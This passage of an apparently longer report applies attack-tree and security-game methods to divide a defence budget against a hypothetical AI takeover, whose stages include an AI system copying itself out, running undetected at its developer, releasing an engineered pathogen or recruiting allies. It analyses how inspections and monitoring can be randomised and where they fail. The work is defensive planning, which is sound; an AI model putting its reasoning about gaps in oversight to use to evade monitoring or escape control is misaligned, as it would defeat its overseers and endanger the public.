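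When branches share a step, the method counts that step more than once. Copae and colleagues then convert the tree into a binary decision diagram that handles all of the defender's choices before any of the attacker's, matching the order in which the two sides act. Their example is a published tree about stealing money from a bank account, either with a stolen card at a cash machine or through online banking. Phishing can give the thief both the username and the password for online banking. Counting this as two separate phishing attacks gives the front (0, 90), (30, 150), (50, 165), where each pair is the defender's spending and the cost of the cheapest theft. The correct front is (0, 80), (20, 90), (50, 140). The simpler calculation overstates the cost of the theft, and a defender with 20 to spend would wrongly conclude that nothing is worth buying. Earlier work on the same tree had reported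 only the 140, the value for a defender with unlimited money.

A front can be very long. If the measures cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the attacker can disable each one for the same amount, then every combination of purchases is on the front, so ten measures produce 1,024 points. In tests on random trees, the fronts stayed manageable. For trees of 300 to 325 nodes, the bottom-up method took about a thousandth of a second and the decision diagrams took about 1,000 seconds. Checking every purchase against every attack took almost 10,000 seconds for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

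### Attackers who break measures or settle for less

All of these calculations assume that a measure holds unless the tree contains a reply to it, and most of them count only attacks that reach the top. *Optimal Security Hardening on Attack Tree Models of Networks* (Dewri, Ray and colleagues, 2012) drops both assumptions. Its attacker can break through any measure by paying a fraction of the measure's price, and the fraction is larger for more expensive measures. The attacker also gains something from every stage it completes. In one of the paper's small examples, the attacker does better by stopping at two lower goals than by reaching the top, because breaking the last measure costs more than the top is worth.

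*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* makes a similar point with a robber who blows up a cash machine but fails to get the money, leaving the owner without a machine. This matters when choosing which stage of a takeover tree to close. If the defender closes stage 3, an AI system that depends on people for power and repairs can't complete a takeover, but it could still release a pathogen. Closing stage 1 prevents the takeover and, if the system must first escape human control, as in the tree, most of the harm along the way. Counting open routes would rate the two options equally, because neither leaves a route to takeover. Minimising the worst remaining damage would distinguish them.

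Dewri and colleagues also show how a defender can go wrong by averaging over attacks. The figures below are the defender's payoffs in an invented case with two possible defences.

| | Attack X | Attack Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Defence Q | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

Defence Q is the better choice, although P has the better average. The attacker gains more from X than from Y whichever defence is in place, so it always chooses X, and against X the defender does better with Q. Once the defender has chosen Q and the attacker X, neither gains by changing its choice alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

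For their network, a full table of this kind would have over four billion cells, with a column for each of 8,192 attack strategies and a row for each of 524,288 combinations of measures. Dewri and colleagues search it by co-evolution instead. A computer generates 100 random defences and 100 random attacks, scores each one against the best opponent from the previous round, and breeds the next round from those that score well. A strategy's score is its average over all the rounds it has survived. Each round also includes the best strategies of the last ten rounds, so that a defence can't win only because a dangerous attack has died out. They ran this for 1,000 rounds, and extending it to 5,000 produced no new leading strategy.

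Dewri and colleagues acknowledge limits to the search. An equilibrium between fixed strategies may not exist, in which case each side keeps having a reason to switch (a defender can respond by varying the protection at random). They also chose the damage and cost figures to reflect the relative importance of the machines, so the results illustrate the method rather than measure a real network.

### Matching the objective to the attacker

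A case with realistic prices shows most clearly how much the choice of objective matters. In *Attack–defense trees for abusing optical power meters*, Fila and Wideł (2019) analysed how an engineering student might reprogram the electricity meter in his flat to lower his bills. They extended a tree from an industry report to 68 nodes, which contain 33 attacks, and adapted the integer program to allow repeated actions. The student can reprogram the meter himself, persuade or force a technician to do it, or get a job with the electricity company. The company can choose from eight measures, which cost between 320 and 13,600 euros.

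A company with 30,000 euros that wants to stop as many attacks as possible should require authentication for any change to the meter's settings, limit what it discloses about its staff online, and check new employees' backgrounds. These measures cost 23,520 euros and stop 31 of the 33 attacks. In the remaining two, the attacker searches through rubbish for information about staff and then bribes or coerces a technician. The more likely of the two to succeed has an estimated 10% chance.

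A company that wants to make the cheapest attack as expensive as possible would spend 21,020 euros on protecting information about its staff, online and on paper, on background checks and on warnings about common tricks. It would leave out the authentication. These measures block every attack that costs the student nothing, but eight attacks remain possible. The cheapest costs 14 euros, for the parts of a homemade optical probe, and has a 26% chance of success. If the student buys a probe for 71.20 euros instead, his chance rises to 64%. A budget of 20,000 euros already raises the cost of the cheapest attack to 14 euros, so by its own standard the company gains nothing from the extra 10,000.

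The probabilities are rough because Fila and Wideł averaged estimates from seven people with the student's background, and the calculation treats the actions in an attack as independent. The ranking of the two purchases would hold even with fairly large errors, since 64% and 10% are far apart. Blocking all 33 attacks costs 33,120 euros. Background checks, at 320 euros, are part of every purchase the program selected, partly because they block both the student who applies for a technician's job and the one who becomes an intern to collect gossip.

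Counting open attacks suits a defender who faces one attacker whose choice is hard to predict, or many attackers with different habits and skills, as an electricity company with thousands of customers does. Raising the cost of the cheapest attack suits a defender whose attacker has a known spending limit, set by what he has or stands to gain. Fourteen euros is below any plausible limit, so this objective fails in the student's case even though the student has little money.

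An AI system capable of attempting a takeover may have the resources for any route and look for the one that is open. Against such a system, a purchase that leaves one route open is worth nothing, however many others it closes. A defender with 50 to spend on the example tree should first look for a measure like the monitoring, which closes a whole stage within the budget. If there isn't one, a1 and b1 get the best score on either count, but b1 doesn't help close stage 1. A defender who expects another 5 next year would do better to buy a1 for 30 and save the remaining 20 towards a2.

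## How should money be divided when no step can be closed completely?

So far, a defender who paid a step's price closed the step. From here on, the prices in the example tree are hardening prices, and paying one only lowers the attacker's odds of completing the step. Guards who watch the developer's computers, for example, will catch some attempts to run undetected there and miss others, and a larger team will miss fewer.

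Small budgets are more useful when the defender can harden steps partially. When steps had to be closed completely, the defender needed 55 to make any difference against an AI system with the resources for any route, so the budget of 50 had no effect. With partial hardening, the same 50 spread over a1 and a2 cuts the attacker's chance of success to about 40%. But the defender then has to choose among many ways of dividing the money that all do some good, instead of just checking whether a stage is closed.

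### When every step costs the same

Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, prove a theorem about this choice. In their attack graph, lines lead from one machine to the next, and an attack along a line succeeds with probability e^(−x) if the defender spends x on that line. This is the partial-hardening formula with a hardening price of 1 and an attacker who always succeeds at an undefended step.

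The attacker picks one path to its target and has to succeed at every line on it. For a path of three lines, the chance is

e^(−x1) × e^(−x2) × e^(−x3) = e^(−(x1 + x2 + x3))

Only the total spent along a path matters, and the attacker takes the path with the least money on it. The defender therefore wants the smallest total on any path to be as large as possible. Fulkerson and Harding (1977) posed the same kind of budget problem for general networks in *Maximizing the minimum source-sink path subject to a budget constraint*. A takeover tree fits this setting if no step occurs twice. An AND gate puts its branches one after another, and an OR gate puts them side by side.

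The theorem concerns a defender who cares only about one target. Take a smallest set of lines that cuts the attacker off from it, and let N be the number of lines in the set. Then the defender can do no better than to divide the whole budget B equally among those N lines and spend nothing elsewhere. The attacker's chance is then

e^(−B/N)

The example tree without stage 3 illustrates the proof. Its smallest cut is {a1, a2}, so N is 2. The routes {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} share no step, so the money on them adds up to at most B, and at least one of them has B/2 or less. The attacker can take that route, which has a chance of at least e^(−B/2). The defender can hold the attacker to this figure by putting B/2 on a1 and B/2 on a2, because every route uses one of them.

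In a larger network, the same argument needs N routes that share no line. Menger's theorem, a result in graph theory, guarantees that these routes exist whenever the smallest cut has N lines. The argument also shows that if all the money goes on the cut, it must be divided equally. If one line of the cut got less than B/N, the route running through that line would have less than B/N spent on it.

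With a budget of 4, the best plan for these two stages leaves the attacker a 0.14 chance of success. Spending the whole budget on stage 2, with 1 on each of its four steps, leaves a 0.37 chance. Dividing it equally among all six steps leaves a 0.26 chance.

### When prices differ

The theorem of Abdallah and colleagues covers steps that all cost the same to harden, but prices in the example range from 20 to 200. The extension to unequal prices below is this report's own, but it uses well-known mathematics.

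Count hardening in units, so that a spending of x on a step with hardening price h buys x/h units. The attacker's chance on a route is then e raised to minus the total number of units along it. Within a stage, the attacker takes the way with the fewest units, so any extra units on the other ways are wasted. Adding one unit to a whole stage therefore means adding one unit to every way through it, which costs the sum of their hardening prices. This sum is the stage price:

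- stage 1: 30 + 25 = 55
- stage 2: 20 + 60 + 30 + 50 = 160
- stage 3: 200

Suppose the defender puts at least m1 units on every way through stage 1, m2 on every way through stage 2 and m3 on c1. This costs at least 55m1 + 160m2 + 200m3, and the attacker's best route has m1 + m2 + m3 units on it. Since no unit costs less than 55, a budget of B can't put more than B/55 units on that route. Spending everything on stage 1 puts exactly that many there. If H is the lowest stage price in the tree, the best plan leaves the attacker a chance of

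e^(−B/H)

Within the stage, the defender divides the money among the ways in proportion to their hardening prices. From a budget of 110, a1 gets 60 and a2 gets 50, which buys two units of hardening for each. An even split would leave a1 with 1.8 units, and the attacker would choose it and succeed 16% of the time instead of 13.5%.

In a tree with more levels, H is the price of the cheapest blocking set, so the defender can find it with the bottom-up rule from the section on blocking sets. The proof replaces the N separate routes with a flow through the network and relies on a duality. *Blocking duality for p-modulus on networks and applications* (Albin, Clemens and colleagues, 2016) sets out this duality for graphs. Suppose every line has a length, and each unit of length is charged at that line's own rate. The lowest cost of making every path at least 1 long is then the price of the cheapest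 cut.

*The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2023) derives much the same quantity in a different way. It gives each machine a sensitivity κ, so that spending x multiplies the attacker's chance of success by e^(−κx). A machine's sensitivity is one divided by its hardening price. For machines that an attacker can use as alternatives, the paper's formulas contain the sum of 1/κ, which is the stage price.

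The result requires a tree built from AND and OR gates in which no step recurs. It can fail if the tree has a voting gate. Suppose the AI system needs to disable any two of three communications networks, each network has a hardening price of 10, and the defender has 30. If the defender spends 15 on each of two networks, the attacker can choose a pair with only 1.5 units on it and has a 0.22 chance of success. Spending 10 on each of the three puts two units on every pair and lowers that chance to 0.14. When steps recur or the tree has voting gates, the defender should solve for the best division directly instead of looking for the cheapest set.

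### What 110 buys

The table compares five ways to spend 110 on the example tree, assuming the AI system is certain to succeed at any step the defender spends nothing on.

| Plan | Units on the attacker's best route | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on stage 1 | 2.00 | 0.135 |
| A third of the money on each stage | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| The same amount on each of the seven steps | 0.86 | 0.42 |
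| Everything on stage 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Everything on stage 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The defender pays to harden every way through a stage, but the attacker uses only one. If an AI system chooses the engineered pathogen, only the 20 spent on b1 out of every 160 spent on stage 2 hinders it. Money spent on step c1 isn't wasted in this way, since every route uses that step. But c1 is still the worst place to spend, because a unit of hardening there costs 200.

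The attacker must pass all three stages, so that requirement alone doesn't make stage 1 the best place to spend. A required stage deserves the money only if the ways through it are few or cheap to harden. If every step in the example had a hardening price of 50, c1 would be the best choice, and spending 110 there would leave the attacker a 0.11 chance of success. With the other steps at their actual prices, c1 would have to cost less than 55 to be a better choice than stage 1. Oruganti and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with several entry points that all lead to one inner machine. When only the final target matters, the shared machine deserves protection only if a unit of hardening there costs less than the combined cost of a unit at every entry point.

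Several stages can also be equally cheap to harden. In the tree with ten stages and four ways through each, suppose every step costs the same to harden. If the defender spends the whole budget on one stage, split equally among its four ways, every route meets a quarter of the budget. If the defender spends equally on all forty steps, each step gets a fortieth, and a route has ten steps, so it also meets a quarter. The two plans are equally good, and so is any mixture of them. *BASCPS* (Abdallah, Woods and colleagues, 2020) works through a smaller case, where every path runs through one shared line near the start and another just before the target. Any split of the budget between those two lines is optimal. A defender whose cheapest stages cost about the same can therefore spread money among them with little or no loss of protection.

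#### Attackers who get a second try

The calculation assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt. In the model of Abdallah and colleagues, the defenders detect and remove an attacker who fails at any point, so it can't try another path. But an AI system that failed to copy itself out might still manage to run undetected at its developer. If it could try every way through a stage, and the attempts succeeded or failed independently, spending 110 on stage 1 would leave it a chance of 0.25 instead of 0.135. Stage 1 would still be the best place to spend the money, because the same amount would leave a chance of 0.58 if spent on stage 3 and 0.94 if spent on stage 2. Repeated attempts help the attacker most at stages with many ways through.

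#### Changing the tree

Oruganti and colleagues also consider design changes to the graph itself. In their model, adding a way in, as a manufacturer does by giving a device a Bluetooth connection, always raises the expected loss. In the example, a third way through stage 1 with a hardening price of 45 would raise the stage price from 55 to 100. The best use of a budget of 110 would then leave the attacker a 0.33 chance of success instead of 0.135.

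Adding another obstacle that every route must pass is more promising, but it doesn't always help. Suppose the defender can create a fourth required stage with one way through it. If its hardening price is 40, the defender should spend the whole budget there, which lowers the attacker's chance of success to 0.06. If the price is 60, the defender should spend nothing there, and the new stage lowers the attacker's chance only if the attacker might fail at it even when it isn't hardened. Oruganti and colleagues find that adding a machine can even raise the expected loss if an attacker who captures it does serious damage there.

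### When hardening runs out

The theorem's case for concentrating the money depends on the exponential curve. Under that curve, each further 55 spent on stage 1 removes 63% of the remaining chance, so stage 2 never becomes the better place to spend, however large the budget. Extra spending on real defences may stop helping sooner. For example, a monitoring team of any size might miss a certain share of attempts because its tools can't detect them.

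Suppose no amount of money can push the attacker's chance at any step below 0.3. Reaching that limit on both ways through stage 1 takes 1.2 units each and costs about 66. Spending more there has no effect, so a defender with 110 has about 44 left. The next cheapest stage is stage 2, where 44 buys about 0.27 of a unit on each of its four ways and lowers the attacker's chance there to 0.76. The chance of a takeover is then 0.3 × 0.76, or about 0.23, compared with 0.30 if all the money went to stage 1.

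Under this limit, the defender should fund the stages in order of price. The first 66 goes to stage 1, the next 193 to stage 2, and anything beyond 259 to stage 3. At a budget of 500, every step is at its limit and the attacker's chance of success is 0.027.

A limit on how far one step can be hardened can weaken its whole stage. If a2 can't be pushed below 0.6 while the other steps have no limit, hardening a1 beyond that point is useless because the attacker would switch to a2. Only 28 is then worth spending on stage 1, and the remaining 82 goes to stage 2. The attacker's chance of a takeover is 0.36, nearly three times as high as without the limit.

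Returns can also diminish gradually. Many of Abdallah and colleagues' results require only that the curve be log-convex, meaning that each further unit of money removes the same share of the remaining chance as the one before, or a smaller share. The exponential curve is the borderline case, where the share stays the same. They also examine e^(−x^a), with a between 0 and 1, where the share keeps shrinking. Their paper uses this curve to describe the odds as seen by a defender who misjudges probabilities, but the algebra is the same if returns actually follow it. They prove that on such a curve it is never best to spend only on the smallest cut if there is a separate, larger cut to spend on, because the first money spent on an untouched step reduces the chance so sharply that it is always worth moving a little there.

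How widely to spread the money depends on how quickly returns fall. If the attacker's chance at each step of the example followed the curve with a = 1/2, e^(−√(x/h)), the best division of 110 would be 68 for stage 1, 23 for stage 2 and 19 for stage 3. Stage 1, the cheapest, would still get more than the other two together. The attacker's overall chance would be 0.17, compared with 0.24 if all the money went to stage 1.

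#### Harm before the takeover

A defender may also want to spread money if the attacker does damage on the way to the final target. Oruganti and colleagues assign a loss to each machine the attacker captures, and find that the defender should sometimes split the budget between the outer and inner parts of a network. Earlier models, which gave all machines the same sensitivity, had recommended protecting only the perimeter or the smallest cut.

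Suppose a defender has a budget of 110, and an attacker has to pass an early stage with a stage price of 160 and then a late one with a stage price of 55. Passing the late stage does 100 of harm. The whole budget should go to the late stage if passing the early stage does less than about 26 of harm, and to the early stage if it does more than about 191. Between those values, the defender should split the money. If the early harm is 50, for example, the best split is 36 for the early stage and 74 for the late one, but this lowers the expected harm only to 60.7, from 63.5 when the late stage gets everything. In the example tree, the defender doesn't have to choose between the cheapest stage and the earliest one if the AI system has to escape human control first, because they are then the same stage.

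### Unequal starting chances

An attacker isn't equally likely to succeed at every undefended step. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues take starting chances of success from published severity scores for known software flaws. For attacks on an electricity system, these range from 0.61 for gaining network access to 0.88 for sending commands. The theorem still holds if the starting chances along every path multiply to the same number. In a takeover tree, this means the ways within a stage have to start out equal, but the stages can differ. If the AI system would have only an even chance at c1 without any spending, the chance of a takeover would halve under every plan that spends nothing on c1, and stage 1 would still be the best place for the money.

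If the attacker's ways through a stage differ in their chance of success, the defender should start with the one most likely to succeed. Suppose a1 would succeed 90% of the time and a2 only 30%. Money spent on a2 does nothing at first, because the attacker would use a1. The defender should spend the first 33 on a1, which brings it down to 30%, and then harden both so that their chances fall together. With a budget of 110, a1 gets 75 and a2 gets 35, and the attacker's chance is 0.07. The earlier split of 60 and 50 would leave it at 0.12.

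Unequal starting chances can also change which stage comes first, because a stage with four ways through it can be a good buy if one of them is much easier than the rest. Suppose a1, a2, c1 and the engineered pathogen, b1, are certain to succeed if left alone, but the other three ways through stage 2 would each succeed only one time in five. Until b1 is down to their level, the defender can harden all of stage 2 by hardening b1 alone, at 20 a unit, which is cheaper than hardening stage 1. The first 32 should go to b1, cutting the chance at stage 2 to 0.2. Another unit there would then cost 160, so the remaining 78 should go to stage 1. This leaves the attacker with a chance of 0.05, compared with 0.135 if the defender had ignored the pathogen.

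These examples assume that a step's hardening price doesn't depend on how likely the attacker is to succeed there to begin with. Security economists often start from a model that Gordon and Loeb published in 2002, in which more spending always lowers the chance of a breach but each extra sum lowers it by less. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) gives the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb considered. In one of them, a weakness with a starting chance v and spending z leaves a chance of

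v^(az + 1)

where a is a constant that measures how productive the spending is. This is an exponential curve too, but its hardening price is 1/(a × ln(1/v)), which grows without limit as v approaches 1. A step that starts at 0.9 costs 6.6 times as much to harden as one that starts at 0.5, and a step that starts at 0.99 costs 69 times as much. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) notes the consequence for a single organisation deciding how much to spend. The best investment is zero when its data are hardly vulnerable and also when they are almost certain to be breached.

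On this curve, the attacker's easiest way through a stage could be the most expensive to harden. The defender would still have to harden it before the other ways through that stage, because the attacker would use it, but the expense might make the whole stage a poor use of money. A defender therefore needs to estimate both what a measure costs and how much it reduces the attacker's remaining chance of success. An expert's view that a step is easy for an AI system isn't enough to decide whether to spend money there.

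Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for both of their families of curves, the best investment is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This limits the size of the budget but doesn't help a defender divide it between steps.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, apply similar reasoning to the largest risks. They describe three layers of defence that a threat must break through before it can cause human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. If c, g and e are the chances that a threat gets through each layer, given that it has got through the ones before, the chance of extinction is

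p = c × g × e

This is an AND gate with three branches. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that halving any one of the three numbers halves p, whichever number is largest. Defenders should therefore ask which number their budget can halve the most times. Comparing absolute changes is misleading, because taking 0.1 off c lowers p a lot if g and e are large and very little if they are small.

In the example tree, halving the attacker's chance of success costs about 38 at stage 1, 111 at stage 2 and 139 at stage 3. A budget of 110 could therefore halve it nearly three times at stage 1, but not quite once at either of the others. These costs answer the question Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask, and also show why a layer can be difficult to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat each layer as a single number, which leaves out how many ways there are through it.

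They argue that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one, as on Gordon and Loeb's curve. Their example is a large asteroid. People could search for asteroids and deflect them, or secure food supplies for the aftermath, but once a large one has struck, it is very likely to cause a global catastrophe whatever anyone does. Money for response would be wasted, so it should go to prevention and resilience.

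Another of their examples is an AI system that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class it as a risk with a deliberate actor at the end, and note that such an actor can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. By their rule, this could be a reason to spend less on resilience against an AI system than against an asteroid, if resilience against the AI system is close to certain to fail and money barely changes that.

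They nevertheless recommend significant spending on all three layers in most cases, because returns diminish: once the defender has made the cheap improvements in one layer, another layer becomes as good a buy. But they add that spreading tends to be best only if the total budget is relatively large. In the example with a limit of 0.3, a budget of 60 should go entirely to stage 1, while a budget of 300 should be split among all three stages. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't specify how the chances change with spending, so they can't say how large a budget must be before spreading is best.

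They also leave out interactions between layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow the research that would make the disease survivable, so spending on response could weaken resilience. In a takeover tree, layers can also reinforce each other. One measure can harden steps in two stages, and comparing separate prices for each stage undervalues it.

Engineers usually justify defence in depth as protection against a barrier that fails unexpectedly, a reason that doesn't depend on diminishing returns. *Maintenance and inspection as risk factors in helicopter accidents*, a study of aviation safety, traces the idea from the moats and walls of old fortifications to the nuclear industry. According to the study, safety should never rest on a single element, and successive barriers should differ in kind. In the example, a defender could follow the rule by moving 10 of the 110 to stage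 2 and another 10 to stage 3. If the tree and its prices are right, this raises the attacker's chance from 0.135 to 0.17, but it gives the defender some protection against a mistake about stage 1.

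## What changes when the attacker studies the defences first?

In the previous section, the attacker already knew where the money went, since it always took the least hardened route, and the defences stayed in place. But a defender with too few guards and auditors to cover every step can reassign them from day to day. The attacker may then learn how often each step is checked without knowing which steps are being checked today.

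### One inspection, two ways through

Suppose the defender can make one inspection a day, of either a1 (copying to outside computers) or a2 (running undetected at the developer), and the inspection always stops an attempt it meets. Without an inspection, the AI system always succeeds at a1 and succeeds at a2 60% of the time. If the defender always inspects a1, the system uses a2 and succeeds 60% of the time.

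Now suppose the defender checks a1 on a randomly chosen share p of days and a2 on the rest. The system's chance of success is 1 − p at a1 and 0.6 × p at a2. Both equal 0.375 when p is 0.625, and any other share gives the system a better chance at one of the two. At an even split, for example, the system would choose a1 and succeed half the time. Randomising therefore lowers the system's chance from 0.6 to 0.375 without any extra inspections, even though the system knows the odds.

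### The security game

This is a small Stackelberg security game, in which the defender commits to a protection plan and the attacker responds after observing it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) defines the general version. The defender has a limited number of resources, such as guards, to protect a set of targets. A target's coverage probability is the chance that a guard is there when it is attacked. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if it is covered and one for each side if it isn't. Coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain needn't equal the other's loss.

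If a target has coverage c, the attacker expects

c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered)

The attacker's best response is to strike the target where its expected payoff is highest, and the defender sets coverage accordingly. *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives an example in which the attacker loses 10 at a covered target and gains 30 at an uncovered one. If the target is covered with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff is 30 − 40c, which reaches zero at 75% coverage. An attacker that can choose not to attack, for a payoff of zero, would then gain nothing by attacking, so partial coverage can deter attacks completely if the attacker loses enough when caught.

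Their rule for setting coverage is to start with the target the attacker likes best and raise its coverage until the next-best target is equally attractive. The defender then raises both together until a third becomes attractive, and so on until the guards run out or some target is fully covered. To bring the attacker's expectation at a target down to x, the defender needs a coverage of

(payoff if uncovered − x) / (payoff if uncovered − payoff if covered)

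Suppose stage 1 had a third way through, where the AI system would succeed with probability 0.3 if uninspected. Covering a1 on 40% of days lowers the probability of success there to 0.6, the same as at a2. Lowering both to 0.3 would take 70% coverage of a1 and 50% of a2, or 1.2 inspections a day. The defender has only one, so the best split is still 62.5% on a1 and 37.5% on a2, with no coverage of the third way. The attacker wouldn't use the third way anyway, because its success probability of 0.3 is lower than the 0.375 available at a1 or a2.

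This rule uses only coverage probabilities, so a defender with 10 guards and 100 targets works with 100 numbers instead of about 17 trillion possible assignments. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that some lottery over assignments produces any set of probabilities that adds up to the number of guards, as long as each guard can go to any single target. The proof doesn't extend to guards who have to cover targets in fixed groups. For example, if one guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, no lottery can cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering target 2.

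### Inspecting routes

An attacker in a takeover tree needs a whole route, so an inspection anywhere along it is enough to stop the attack. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games* analyses this kind of game on a street map, where an attacker travelling to a target fails if there is a checkpoint on its path. In *Urban Security*, Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010) also randomise the protection of buildings in a road network.

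The argument behind the smallest-cut theorem carries over to random inspections. Without stage 3, the routes {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} share no step, so one inspection can't cover both. An AI system that always succeeds at an unchecked step can therefore find a route with at most a 50% chance of being checked. The defender can achieve that 50% by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to check a1 or a2. Spreading the inspection evenly over the four steps of stage 2 catches only 25% of attempts. In general, if the smallest cut has N steps and the defender has k inspections, the best plan leaves the attacker a 1 − k/N chance of success.

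With stage 3 included, the smallest cut is c1 alone, so a single inspector posted there permanently would stop every route. The advice on hardening differed only because of the prices, since an inspection costs the same at every step here. The defender should randomise only if the inspections can't cover the whole smallest cut.

### When being watched helps the defender

A rock, paper, scissors player who announces a move will lose, but announcing a plan to play each move at random with equal odds does no harm. Korzhyk and colleagues explain why a defender who can commit to the odds of making each choice does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose simultaneously. The defender can always announce the odds from that equilibrium, and sometimes other odds work better.

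One of their examples has a single guard, three targets and an attacker that strikes two targets at once.

| | Sensitive target | Each of two ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff, guarded | −10 | 0 |
| Defender's payoff, unguarded | −11 | −3 |
| Attacker's payoff, guarded | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker's payoff, unguarded | 3 | 2 |

A guard at the sensitive target hardly reduces the harm of an attack there, but it can steer away an attacker who sees how often each target is guarded. The defender guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time and each of the two ordinary targets a sixth of the time, which makes all three equally attractive to the attacker. Guarding the sensitive target slightly more often then sends the attacker to the ordinary ones, and the defender loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see these odds, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack, so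 the defender does better to guard an ordinary one. The attacker then strikes the sensitive target and one of the others, and the defender loses 12.5.

The defender often doesn't know whether the attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter if the attacker strikes only one target and a guard who can be assigned to several targets can also be assigned to only some of them. The best plan against a watching attacker is then also an equilibrium plan against one that isn't watching. They also tested 1,000 random ten-target games for each combination of settings. When guards had to cover fixed groups of targets but the attacker struck only once, the two kinds of plan conflicted in fewer than 6% of games. Conflicts were much more common with two or three simultaneous attacks.

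For a takeover, it is reasonable to treat the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. Letting the attacker see the odds then neither helps nor harms the defender, since a capable attacker could work out the best odds anyway. Steering the attacker becomes useful again when the defender also cares how much harm each route does. If a takeover attempt with a pathogen would kill far more people than one through allies in government, the defender might guard against pathogens mainly to push the AI system towards the other route.

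### Attackers that plan around a blocked step

*Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans*, by Letchford and Vorobeychik, models the attacker as a planner, whereas the simplest security games treat an attack as a single choice of target. The attacker starts with some capabilities, and each action requires certain facts to be true and makes others true or false. The defender first pays for measures that remove some actions, and the attacker then looks for the remaining plan with the highest value after costs. In the paper's example, an intruder wants to read a database and alter a website, by hacking or by breaking into the building. The best defence blocks several actions but leaves an indirect route open, because blocking every route would cost more than it saves.

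The method works on the example tree with the attacker's burdens from the section on fixed budgets. Suppose a takeover is worth 25 to the AI system on that scale. The defender starts with no purchases and alternates between finding the system's best plan and finding the cheapest defence against all the plans found so far:

1. The system's best plan is a1, b1, c1, with a burden of 21. The cheapest defence is to close b1 for 20.
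2. The system replans with a1, b2, c1, for 23. The cheapest defence against both plans is to close a1 for 30.
3. The system replans with a2, b1, c1, for 24. The cheapest defence against all three is to close a1 and b1 for 50.
4. The cheapest remaining route has a burden of 26, which is more than the takeover is worth, so the process stops.

The defender has needed to examine only three of the eight routes. If a takeover were worth 27, the process would run for another round and end at the cheapest blocking set, which costs 55.

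Letchford and Vorobeychik also drop the assumption that an attacker keeps its gains, so one action can undo what an earlier one achieved. This change makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. It is at least as hard as finding the smallest blocking set, and probably harder. Their alternating method still reaches the exact answer eventually, and it usually needs only a small share of the possible plans.

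A defender also has to make an assumption about how the attacker breaks ties. Security games usually assume that an attacker with two equally good options takes the one the defender prefers, because a tiny change in the odds of a block can make that option strictly better for the attacker. Letchford and Vorobeychik point out that this reasoning fails when the defender blocks each action with certainty or not at all. They tested the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions and found a negligible difference, but a defender who can't tolerate a single error should use the pessimistic one.

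Other models include chance. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's most general version, actions have uncertain results and the attacker chooses its next move accordingly, but the calculation has to list every possible state of the world. Panda and Vorobeychik, in *Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs*, describe the states more compactly, which gives nearly optimal answers for larger problems. Mediouni, Nouri and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Security Risks through Attack Strategies Exploration*, search for good attacks with a genetic algorithm, estimate their cost and success by simulation, and choose defences against the best one found. These defences may fail against a cleverer attacker that finds a plan the algorithm missed. Defenders can also use decoy computers, known as honeypots, so that an attacker that can't tell which machines are real risks exposing itself with each move.

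Network interdiction is an older relative of these models. One side cuts links in a network to reduce what the other can get through it. The usual examples are a smuggler moving drugs and an enemy trying to black out a power grid. Letchford and Vorobeychik describe a study by Brown and colleagues of how to delay a nuclear weapons programme for as long as possible. A measure that adds a year to a route without closing it is useless in a blocking set, but it would be very useful in a model of delay.

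### When both sides spend

In all of these games the defender's money meets an attacker with fixed abilities. An AI system might also put more effort into whichever steps it expects to be well defended. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, study a contest in which both sides spend at the same time and the higher spender wins each target, with ties going to the defender. They consider two types of network:

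- In a weakest-link network, the defender must hold every target, so one breach loses everything. The alternative ways through a stage have this form.
- In a best-shot network, the defender needs to hold only one target, so the attacker must win everywhere. A series of required stages with one way through each has this form.

The outcome depends on a number α, the defender's relative strength. If the prize is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker, and there are n targets, then

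α = D / (n × A) for a weakest-link network

α = n × D / A for a best-shot network

When α is above 1, the attacker expects to gain nothing and stays away with probability 1 − 1/α. When α is below 1, the defender expects to gain nothing and leaves everything undefended with probability 1 − α. With four targets and a prize worth the same to both sides, a defender who must hold all four leaves them all undefended 75% of the time, while a defender who needs to hold only one faces no attack 75% of the time.

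Both sides have to be unpredictable, because an opponent who knew where one side was strong would outspend it there and save money elsewhere. In a weakest-link network, the attacker picks one target at random to attack. In a best-shot network, the defender picks one target at random to defend, while the attacker has to spend on all of them.

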